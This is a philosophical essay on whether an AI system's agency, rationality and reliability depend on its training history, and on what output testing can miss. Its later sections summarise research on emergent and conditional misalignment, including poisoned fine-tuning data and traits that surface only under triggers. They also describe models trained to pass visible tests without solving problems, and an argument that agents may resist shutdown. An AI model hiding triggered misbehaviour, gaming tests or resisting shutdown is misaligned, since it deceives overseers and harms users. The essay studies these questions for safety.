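Butlin grants that learning is necessary but thinks Dretske's account still counts too many systems as acting for reasons. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, it assigned each labelled picture a probability for each of 1,000 categories, and a procedure then adjusted the parameters to make the correct label more likely next time. Eventually pictures of pandas produced a characteristic pattern of activity, which led to the answer "panda". Training preserved the connection between the pattern and the answer because the pattern goes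 with pandas, so AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't pursue any goal. Butlin compares it to a heart, which has a function but isn't an agent.

AlexNet's training is an example of supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct output and the system's outputs don't affect its next input. In reinforcement learning, the feedback includes a number called the reward, and each output helps determine the next input. For example, a system called DQN learned from the pixels on the screen and changes in the score to play Atari video games as well as people do, without being told which moves were correct.

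Such a system has to discover the value of moves that pay off only later. DQN does so with a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action that looks best there, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a player in a corridor can take a coin worth 2 points, which ends the game, or go through a door that earns nothing but leads to a chest worth 10. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and it corrects each error completely. The first time it opens the chest, its estimate for doing so rises to 10. The next time it goes through the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for the door rises to 9. From then on it prefers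 the door to the coin because the door leads to the chest.

Butlin holds that something is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, in response to inputs, because of a process that includes learning and has what he calls sensitivity to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs must influence the process, and the process must serve to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode. A robot that follows a programmer's route through a maze does not qualify because it never learned the route. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally does not qualify either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces.

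Researchers' use of the word "agents" for reinforcement learners is weak evidence for Butlin's view. The forum post *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* calls the term loaded and recommends the neutral word "policy" for the trained system.

Engineers often switch off learning once a system plays well enough. Butlin thinks the frozen system is still an agent, because its outputs result from the right kind of process. The engineers could then record what this system does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. Butlin says this mimic would not be an agent, because its training would be sensitive only to whether its outputs matched the record.

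Together, these verdicts make agency depend directly on the past. If the door began to lead to a trap, the frozen player and the mimic would both keep going through it. They differ only in how they came to prefer the door, and even that difference is partial, since the record favours the door only because the original player learned what was behind it. Butlin replies, correctly, that this learning took place outside the mimic, but it is unclear why agency should depend on where the learning took place. We can usually find out whether an apprentice cook has merely copied his master by giving him an unfamiliar ingredient, but no such test could distinguish the mimic from the frozen player.

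Butlin's deeper reason for appealing to history is that it can explain what counts as success. A list of everything a system is disposed to do includes its mistakes without marking them as mistakes. According to the selected-effects theory of function, a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, a trait's function is to do whatever caused it to be selected. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so a heart that thumps without pumping fails to perform its function.

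The theory needs limits. Butlin mentions a leaking gas hose that nobody can mend because the fumes overcome everyone who tries. The leak persists because of this effect, but poisoning people isn't its function. Nicholas Shea therefore names particular processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Butlin adds that learning gives a whole system a goal if the system uses information about the effects of its outputs to obtain more reward. A system like DQN therefore has a goal, while AlexNet only has parts with functions.

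### Language models trained in both ways

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. The text supplies the correct answer, and the model's predictions don't affect what it reads next. Butlin therefore concluded in 2022 that models with only this training are not agents. When such a model writes a paragraph, each word becomes part of its next input, so choosing words for what they make possible later could be useful, but this training doesn't reward the model for doing so.

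Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding replies that people rate highly. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compares models before and after this stage. The later versions are worse at predicting text, even the kind of conversation they are supposed to produce. This suggests they no longer simply imitate text, but it doesn't show that they choose words for their consequences, since a model could become a worse predictor for other reasons.

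Butlin returned to the question in *The agency in language agents*. The abstract, which PhilPeople lists, acknowledges that systems built around language models may not seem to be agents at all, because they select their outputs by querying those models. The teaching slides in Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise Butlin's verdicts:

| System | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|
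| Chatbot without further training | Borderline, depending on how systematically it learns from its prompt |
| Chatbot with reinforcement learning from human ratings | Yes, though its training rewards single replies and not whole conversations |
| Language model with a memory, a list of goals and periodic reflection | Yes |
| Language model that evaluates its own attempts in order to do better | Clearly yes |

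For example, one language model with memory and goals played a character in a simulated town of 25 inhabitants. Given the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, the character invited others and collected their suggestions. By Butlin's standard, a model should also be a clearer case of agency if developers reward it for the outcome of a long task rather than for each reply.

A system may be an agent without acting for reasons. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) suggests that we can reasonably speak of action for reasons when a reinforcement learner uses a model of its environment to search through possible consequences. In the corridor example, DQN has only a high number attached to the door. A system that chose the door because it predicted the chest would have something more like a reason. This requirement concerns what the system does when it chooses, not how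 it learned.

Butlin also thinks that desire requires more than having a goal. According to the slides, a system must, among other things, acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them cohere. The characters in the town fail this condition because designers gave them fixed goals. Part of the support comes from Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is disposed to turn on radios but sees nothing good in doing so. His urge seems unlike an ordinary desire, but that may be because it has no connection with anything else he cares about now. If an accident gave him a set of desires that fitted together, it isn't obvious that he would still lack something.

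In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea (2025) also thinks AI agents need some coherence among their goals. He describes the mechanisms that produce this coherence in terms of what a system represents and computes. Two systems that acquired the same mechanisms in different ways could therefore be equally coherent, provided their states represented the same things.

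### Whose behaviour is it?

In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) argues that an agent must control what it does, so the mechanism that produces its behaviour must belong to it. Räz thinks the mechanism becomes the agent's own only through learning.

Räz illustrates the argument with a simple model that plays an "invasion game". An attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the defender blocks the attack by moving the same way. At first the defender chooses each direction with probability 0.5, whichever arrow it sees. Each successful block makes that response more likely, so the defender learns what the arrows mean. Räz compares this defender with two that cannot learn. One has the correct responses built in and plays perfectly from the start, while the other always moves at random. He thinks the designers control the built-in responses and nobody controls the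 random ones. The learner's responses are neither the designers' choice nor mere chance, so its later moves are, in a very rudimentary sense, its own actions.

In another version of the game, the arrows reverse their meaning after 250 rounds. The learner can adapt, but the defender with built-in responses now loses every time. These two defenders differ in their past and in their present ability to learn. To separate these differences, suppose designers build a new defender with the learner's present probabilities and learning rule. It will play as well and adapt as quickly as the learner. If control is the ability to keep one's behaviour on target, the new defender has as much control as the learner. Räz can reply that the designers chose its responses. That would be a good reason to credit the designers with its first victory, but not obviously a reason to deny that it controls its moves.

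A stricter view of ownership would exclude the learner too, since its designers chose its learning rule. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that language models are autonomous agents, partly because a language model isn't the product of its own activity. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, define agency partly by the history an agent can access. If the agent accesses that history through present memories or records, its agency may depend on the past only indirectly.

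Räz cites John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that people are morally responsible for what they do only if the mechanism behind it is their own. They hold that this ownership is essentially historical, and that people make the mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, as children learn to do.

Suppose a surgeon secretly alters a woman's brain overnight, and she wakes up making decisions ruthlessly. We might hesitate to blame her for what she does that morning, although we would blame a colleague who had become just as ruthless over many years. But if both sell their shares on the same good evidence that the price will fall, both sales seem equally rational. The woman's history may therefore affect whether she is to blame without affecting whether her choice is rational.

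### Swampman and a network made by chance

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks like the original, but he has never learned anything and evolution did not shape him. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses the case as a challenge to theories on which the content of an internal state (what it is about) depends on its history. If those theories are correct, Swampman at first has no thoughts about anything. Butlin similarly accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

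The machine version consists of two networks with identical parameters, one trained and the other produced by a random number generator. This coincidence is extremely unlikely for a large language model but easy to arrange in the invasion game, where the defender has only two probabilities to set, one for each arrow. If a computer picks each at random between 0 and 1, the chance that both are within 0.01 of perfect play is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. We can then train another defender until its probabilities match. Both defenders see an arrow and block the attack, but on Räz's account, only the trained one has acted. On Butlin's account, probably neither is an agent, because a defender's moves don't affect which arrow it sees next. But the same distinction would apply between a trained DQN and a duplicate produced by chance.

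Suppose the researchers had generated thousands of defenders and kept the best one. This is a simple form of selection, so on the selected-effects theory the chosen defender's responses might have a function. Similarly, a stone can become a paperweight when someone keeps it on a desk to hold down papers. But the researchers' decision to keep the defender changed nothing inside it, so it would be strange if that decision determined whether the defender could act for reasons.

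Shea responds to Swampman by arguing that functions can arise after creation. As Landau and Keren explain, he accepts that a new Swampman would have no settled representational content. But once Swampman starts interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback, his internal states can acquire content by playing a stable role in his successes. The same would apply to the randomly produced defender if it had a learning rule.

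This makes the historical view easier to accept, because Swampman doesn't need an evolutionary past, but it doesn't help with his first few minutes. If he sees a lorry and jumps out of the way before his states have any content, he isn't jumping because he thinks a lorry is coming. A month later he might make the same jump for that reason, with much the same activity in his brain. A randomly produced network that could not learn would never acquire content in the way Shea describes, by learning from feedback, however well it performed.

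Even if the historical theories are right about Swampman, he isn't a counterexample to the time-slice view. If Swampman has no beliefs, his mental state differs from that of the man he physically duplicates, so comparing them doesn't test whether history affects rationality when mental states are the same. History would help to determine their mental states, and those states could still determine what is rational for them.

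Other theories of content may not require a special history. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers the view that internal states represent something when their structure mirrors it and the system uses this resemblance to succeed at a task. For example, a rat's brain contains cells whose connections mirror the layout of places around it, and the rat may use these cells to find a short route. If we can say what the task is without appealing to the past, an accidental duplicate of the rat could represent the same places immediately.

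### Arguments from training against machine minds

Critics often appeal to training to deny that language models have minds. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call arguments from causal history "etiological" and distinguish two kinds. Some try to show that a mental explanation is unnecessary. For example, if a model says it is in pain, we needn't suppose that it feels anything, because it learned from text in which people describe their pain. Others try to show that the model's history rules out a mental explanation. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues argued that a language model produces text without communicative intent, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

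A superfluity argument uses training as evidence about what explains a model's behaviour, while an exclusion argument depends on the stronger claim that having the mental state requires a certain history.

A superfluity argument succeeds only if the explanation from training competes with the mental explanation and is better. Grzankowski and colleagues think the two often don't compete. We can explain why someone reached for a glass by describing her nerve cells, and it can still be true that she wanted a drink. Similarly, a model may have to reason in order to predict text. It might continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by solving a small problem in logic or by using a memorised answer, and we can't tell which just from knowing that it learned to predict words.

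A model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello provides some evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that researchers could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When they altered this activity, the model's predictions changed accordingly. The training data didn't describe the board, but keeping track of the board helps to predict legal moves. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects such states much as evolution selects useful traits, and they don't think it matters that mutations are random while changes to a network's parameters are steps towards lower error. If they are right, the model's training helps to explain how its states came to represent the board. The model could then meet Dretske's conditions, although Butlin would deny that it was an agent, because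 it learned only to predict the next move.

Explaining a language model's behaviour by its training is simpler than explaining it by beliefs or reasoning, but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that it is also less informative. "It learned to predict text" fits almost anything a language model might do. If we say a model can work out what other people believe, we can predict that it will pass new tests of that ability, and that prediction may be wrong. They conclude that superfluity arguments are harder to make than their defenders realise. They make an exception for reports of conscious experience, where training on similar reports plausibly does compete with consciousness as an explanation.

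They are more pessimistic about exclusion arguments, for two reasons. First, it is hard to show that a model lacks the relevant history or ability. A model whose reward depends on people's preferences may well learn to represent what people want and intend, which weakens Bender's argument. Second, it is hard to show that the missing feature is necessary. For example, some people argue that language models cannot be conscious because they have no bodies, but cognitive scientists disagree about whether consciousness requires a body.

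Butlin's argument that the mimic is not an agent is also an exclusion argument, though it has advantages over the ones they criticise. We know exactly how the mimic learned, and the theory of functions offers some explanation of why that should matter. But the argument still depends on the premise that nothing can act without the right past. Someone who thinks the randomly produced defender acts when it blocks an attack will reject that premise, and further facts about how the mimic learned won't change their mind.

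## Judging artificial agents by outputs or by training history

Developers mostly judge artificial systems by testing their outputs. If an action's history affects whether it is rational, such tests might leave something out. The argument for this would be:

1. An action's rationality depends partly on its trajectory.
2. An artificial system's training is part of the trajectory of its actions.
3. So a system's outputs alone can't show whether it acts rationally.

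None of the trajectory-dependent views described so far includes a proposal for testing AI systems, so this argument is a reconstruction. Its strength depends on the opening premise, because if the past matters only through its traces in the present, testers could in principle examine those traces and ignore the training. Even Jones's view might allow this, since a present readiness to correct oneself may be all the self-monitoring her view requires.

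The conclusion could be true even if the premise is false, because the time-slice view also judges agents by their states of mind, not their outputs. Suppose two programs both advise a shop to order 40 umbrellas for a rainy week. One has used the weather forecast, while the other answers "40" every week. Their outputs match, but only the first program is responding to a reason to order umbrellas. The shopkeeper could discover this by asking again in a dry week, without knowing how either program was built. Outputs can therefore reveal a lot if testers choose the right situations. But nobody can test a system in every situation, and its training may indicate what it would do in the untested ones.

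### A definition based on behaviour

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a standard that ignores how a system learned. They define an action as perfectly rational if it comes from a policy that maximises true value in the system's present situation. An action's true value is the total reward the system can expect if it takes that action and then makes the best choices available, in the environment where people actually use it. Any worse action involves a loss:

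loss = Q\*(s, a°) − Q\*(s, a).

Here Q\* is the true value, s is the situation, a° is the perfectly rational action and a is the action the system takes. Suppose a delivery robot can take a canal path worth 10 or a main road worth 7. If it takes the road, its loss is 3, regardless of how it learned to prefer roads.

The definition judges an action by its expected value, not its result. If the robot takes the canal path and a tree falls on it, the loss is still zero, because the path had the higher expected value. But the definition also counts facts that the robot couldn't have known. Suppose the council closed the path an hour ago, which reduces its value to 2. A robot with no way of learning this will take the path and incur a loss of 5, so its choice isn't perfectly rational under the definition. By ordinary standards, the choice seems as reasonable as that of Broome's hotel guest, who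 stays in the room because nothing suggests a fire.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be rational relative to its own beliefs and still choose an objectively worse action. They prefer the objective standard because training is too large and opaque to examine easily, and because behaviour bears more directly on how a system affects people. These are good reasons to measure behaviour, but they don't show that rationality depends on behaviour alone.

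Before anyone uses the robot, its makers can measure its average loss in training but not how much it will lose in its new surroundings. Qian and colleagues add up the losses over a sequence of actions and call the difference between training and real use the rational risk gap. If the robot loses 1 per delivery in training and 4 in real use, the gap is 3.

Part of the gap arises because the new environment differs from the training environment, and the rest because the system generalizes poorly from its training. Qian and colleagues prove an upper limit on each part. The limit on the first part grows with the distance between the two environments. The limit on the second depends on how complex the system's possible value functions are, and includes a term proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of training episodes. In their experiments, DQN learned two small simulated tasks, driving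 a taxi and walking beside a cliff. Changes to the environment made its choices worse, and training in varied environments improved them.

Predicting an artificial agent's actions requires facts about its training, even under a theory on which those facts don't affect whether the actions are rational. Two robots may have the same average loss in training, but if one trained in the town where it will work and the other in a simulation of somewhere else, the loss is a better guide to how the first will perform on the job.

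### What identical test results can hide

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI system that chooses between two medical treatments. Testers know that treatment A works for exactly 40 percent of ordinary patients and treatment B for exactly 60 percent. The patient's blood pressure also affects the result. The testers can infer little from these rates about which treatment the system will choose for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level.

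Bellot and colleagues construct two world models, meaning representations of what causes what, that agree about everything the testers have observed. They disagree about the new patients:

| World model | A works for | B works for | System chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possibility | 20% | 80% | B |
| The alternative | 80% | 40% | A |

The testers could watch the system treat ordinary patients forever without learning which model it uses. Bellot and colleagues also prove that the testers can still rule out at least one choice in the new setting if the data satisfy a certain inequality. Otherwise, for every choice, some world model that fits the data would favour it.

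This result assumes that the system has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the testers observe it. Bellot and colleagues say this might be reasonable if the system learned by reinforcement in that environment. Here too, knowing how the system was trained makes the behavioural evidence more useful.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) is more hopeful for people who rely on outputs, because it shows that an agent's policy and goal can together reveal its world model. However, a policy includes what the agent would do in situations it hasn't met, and testers see only a sample of that behavior.

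When tests run out, training can supply a starting probability. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each offer a pharmacy a program that checks prescriptions. Of programs trained the way Alder trains them, 1 percent have a dangerous defect. Of those trained Birch's way, 10 percent do. Sound programs always pass the pharmacy's tests, and defective ones pass half the time. Both programs pass. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that Alder's program is defective is now

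(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.005,

and the probability for Birch's is

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.053.

The results are identical, but Birch's program is about ten times as likely to be defective. If a defect would cost the pharmacy 1,000 and double-checking the program would cost 20, the expected cost of skipping the check is about 5 for Alder's program and 53 for Birch's. So the pharmacy should pay for the check only if it buys from Birch.

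More tests might remove this difference. If each new test independently catches half of the remaining defective programs, the probability that Birch's program is defective falls to about 0.3 percent after five passes. But perhaps half of the defective programs pass every time, because their defect appears only in situations that the tests leave out. The probability would then stay at 5.3 percent however often the pharmacy repeated the tests.

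The calculation also requires knowing how often each kind of training produces defects. Nobody has these figures for most ways of training a large model, but recent experiments show that particular details of training can predict defects that ordinary tests miss.

### Insecure code and poisoned fish

These experiments use fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then began to behave badly on general questions, and the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a coding model from the Qwen family. The models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task emergent misalignment.

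Other models in the study learned to write the same insecure code, but for users who gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class on security. These models didn't become broadly misaligned on the original tests. The two groups learned from identical answers, and the difference in their behavior came from the requests before those answers, so someone who examined only the answers in the training data couldn't have predicted it.

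In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for faults that ordinary questions don't expose. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20 percent of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. The fine-tuned model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It did as well as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness.

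The same pattern appeared after training on insecure code. Here the test questions resembled the training data because the model was instructed to format its answer as Python code, or because the user claimed to be preparing a class.

| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers to questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
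| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for educational purposes | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless examples | near 0% | 0.41% |

So some of the models that wrote insecure code for teaching were less harmless than they had seemed. But GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time after the educational training, even when the questions resembled that training. The later harmless training also removed nearly all of the problem. Dubiński and colleagues call their experiments small-scale and artificial, but they point out that real training data also mix a few bad examples with many good ones.

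The exact percentages call for some caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates of emergent misalignment change substantially when researchers score the same outputs with a different judge or threshold. The usual measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The choice of judge might well affect the 8.7 percent figure, but it is less likely to explain why the same model does so much worse on fishing trips than on road trips.

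In these cases, testers can use the training history to decide which questions to ask. Someone who knew about the poisoned fish recipes would think of asking about fishing, and the model's answers would then reveal the fault. The outputs are still the evidence of misbehaviour, but without the history hardly anyone would know where to look for it.

### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give another comparison between training histories in *Inoculation Prompting*, which tests a method of preventing such faults. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then answered other questions the same way. In another run, they used the same problems and answers but added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training. When they removed the instruction afterwards, the model answered in English,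 though still often in capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's general behaviour during training. They reduced emergent misalignment in a similar way, by telling models during training that they were malicious and evil. A placebo instruction that was worded much like an effective one but didn't mention the insecure code had no such effect.

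In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on programs that passed the visible test but didn't solve the problem. Models whose training instructions asked for such programs later produced fewer of them when nobody asked. The more strongly an instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training, the better training with it usually prevented that behaviour afterwards. In four cases, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The prediction failed in a fifth case, in which none of the instructions affected the model's behaviour before training. Small changes in wording also mattered a lot. In one setting, an instruction beginning "Behave as if" worked much better than one beginning "Respond as if".

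Inoculation can also conceal a fault. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with many harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models said their name was Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used a format from the training data. Training with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most runs when the test omitted the instruction. When the researchers restored it, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent. Some models called themselves Hitler even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A developer who knew the original instruction's wording would have good reason to test variations on it.

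### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Sometimes even the full training data look harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phenomenon that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. Researchers tell a model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a second model on the rest. The second model sometimes starts to say that its favourite animal is the cat. The training data contain only numbers, so a developer would have no reason to ask the second model about animals without knowing which model produced the numbers and what that model had been told.

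Nief and colleagues show that this kind of learning is fragile. Their student models learned through LoRA, a method that trains a small adjustment to a model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest for adjustments of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. In one experiment, a student that had learned from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned them in 97.9 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in 0.9 percent when tested with a different one.

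A developer who knew only that the teacher loved wolves could predict very little, because the size of the adjustment and the wording of the system prompt mattered as much as the source of the data. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies.

A model's state before fine-tuning can also be informative. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of models reading test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. They could predict from this activity how aligned the answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning.

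### How far training carries over to new situations

Training history would be poor evidence if training had no influence on what systems do in new situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argue that artificial agents may resist being shut down. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the situations it met during training, which implies that training has no influence on what it does in new ones. Under this assumption, for every such function that favours shutting down in a new situation, another equally likely one favours something else, so an agent with many other options will probably not shut down.

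Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption with an example. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. They have never been in this situation, but they have learned not to steal or frighten children, so they will almost certainly walk away. On Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an artificial agent would have at most a one in four chance of walking away, however many lessons about theft its training had included. Thorstad argues that leading systems instead learn to represent features such as theft and danger and apply what they have learned to new cases, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

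This is a convincing objection to treating all the possibilities as equally likely, and Thorstad doesn't claim that systems always behave well in unfamiliar situations. But the fish recipes show that training can carry over through features nobody had in mind. Poison in a recipe has no sensible connection with what to do on a fishing trip, so a developer who relied on common sense would have predicted that the model would treat fishing trips and road trips alike, much as Thorstad predicts for garden snakes and albino snakes. Training does constrain behaviour in new situations, but it takes experiments to find out which features matter.

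### Whether the present system makes its history redundant

All of these training histories affected behaviour by changing the models' parameters. A time-slice theorist can therefore object that history is only a substitute for knowledge of the present system. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, explain that a language model's reply depends on its parameters, the text it currently has before it and a random draw, unless someone intervenes inside the model. In terms of probability,

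P(reply | parameters, text, history) = P(reply | parameters, text).

Two models with the same parameters, given the same text, have the same probability of producing any particular reply. This would be true even if one resulted from years of training and the other, like Swampman, from an accident. If the pharmacy could tell from the parameters alone whether Birch's program was defective, the 10 percent would no longer matter.

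It is easy to construct a matched pair of chatbots. Suppose a chatbot promised a user yesterday not to reveal a recipe, and the transcript of that conversation is still part of its input. An engineer gives an identical copy a forged transcript containing the same promise. Both are now equally likely to reveal the recipe, although only one of them made the promise. Yesterday's conversation affects what the first chatbot does only through the transcript, just as the doctor's warning affected the woman who refused grapefruit juice only through her memory.

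A full account of a system that is still learning has to include more than its parameters and text. Schulz and Scheuber mention the running statistics of the training procedure and any stored experience that the procedure will reuse. These do not affect the next reply, but they influence how the system will change. They are still facts about the present, so the objection stands.

Someone who thinks a system's history is part of what makes it an agent can accept all this. Butlin, for example, can grant that two systems would behave identically and still deny that both are agents. But a difference that never affects behaviour wouldn't help the pharmacy choose a program. If the pharmacy should care about training, it is because training is evidence of how a program will behave.

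The best reply to the objection is that nobody has a full account of a large model. An engineer may have every parameter on file and still not know what the model will do in an untested situation. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, discusses attempts to detect a model's beliefs from its internal activity. Some of these methods fail when a sentence is simply negated. Fleig-Goldstein expects identifying beliefs and desires inside AI systems to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

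That may be too pessimistic, since finding a defect needn't require a complete catalogue of beliefs. Nief and colleagues traced some of their students' love of animals to how fine-tuning had changed the processing of a single word, "Qwen", in the system prompt. When they switched off that change, most of the effect disappeared. But they already knew which trait to look for and how it had got there. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject also leaves detectable traces in a model's activity, according to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). To measure these traces, inspectors need to compare the model with an earlier version, which is itself part of the training record.

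Goals may be even harder to identify. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. No route is better than another for finding cheese, so the mouse's movements can't show whether it wants any. If there is cheese and the mouse runs to it, we still don't know whether it wants this piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. They argue that looking inside the mouse raises the same problem of telling similar goals apart, and conclude that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness. A record of the mouse's training wouldn't settle the question either. If its trainers always rewarded it with cheese when it was hungry, the record would fit all three goals.

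Another weakness of information about training is that it usually comes from the developer. When the evaluation organisation METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made the evaluators more confident that their results weren't misleading (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received access to the model, its unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published findings. A developer's answers can make test results more informative only if the answers are honest and complete.

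### Safety, competence, rationality and responsibility

How much the history matters also depends on what people want to know. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) finds that no single definition of rationality serves every purpose, and a pharmacy might ask about other things besides rationality.

The pharmacist can best judge how competent Birch's program is by its performance on a large sample of real prescriptions. If it catches 990 of 1,000 dangerous combinations, it is good at catching them, however it learned to. Safety is harder to test because it can depend on rare situations. The same program may approve a lethal dose whenever the patient's address contains the word "harbour". The training history is most useful here because it can suggest which rare situations to test.

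To find out whether the program acts rationally, the pharmacist needs to know what it responds to. Suppose it rejects a prescription for a patient with an allergy to the drug. It may have responded to the allergy, or it may reject everything from that doctor. The pharmacist can change the doctor's name and keep the allergy, then keep the name and remove the allergy. These are still tests of outputs, but they vary one possible reason at a time. If the program responds to nothing relevant, it may be a mistake to describe its behaviour in terms of reasons. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) borrows methods from social scientists who study unfamiliar cultures to decide when strange behaviour is irrational and when it is better explained in non-rational terms.

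A system can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. A program that helps a thief choose medicines to steal might be competent and instrumentally rational, but it wouldn't be safe. A prescription checker that rejected every prescription would never approve a lethal dose, but it would be useless.

Judging whether an agent is responsible under a norm requires another kind of evidence. Fleig-Goldstein argues that following the norm is neither necessary nor sufficient. A pharmacist who makes a mistake can still be committed to accuracy, and a machine that makes none may have no such commitment. Fleig-Goldstein's test of commitment is whether a system changes its methods appropriately when its own limits change, to keep performing as well as it can. For example, a pharmacist who has lost her glasses might slow down and ask a colleague to read the labels. The test concerns present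 capacities, so someone could carry it out without knowing how the system learned.

The past matters more directly when we ask which people are responsible for what a system does. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) traces a system's behaviour back through its training to the intentions of the people who built it and set its goals. Developers who deliberately make a system's outputs partly random are still responsible for that choice, to a degree that depends on what they knew or should have known about rare bad results. The paper holds that this chain would break only if a system could replace its goals with ones that didn't derive from any human input, and that no existing system can do this.

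Suppose Birch skipped its safety checks to save money, while a third company, Cedar, made every reasonable check but a saboteur altered its data. By coincidence, their programs end up with identical parameters. The programs are equally competent and dangerous, and the pharmacy has the same reason to reject both. But Birch is to blame for its program's defect in a way that Cedar isn't, and nobody could discover this difference by inspecting the programs.
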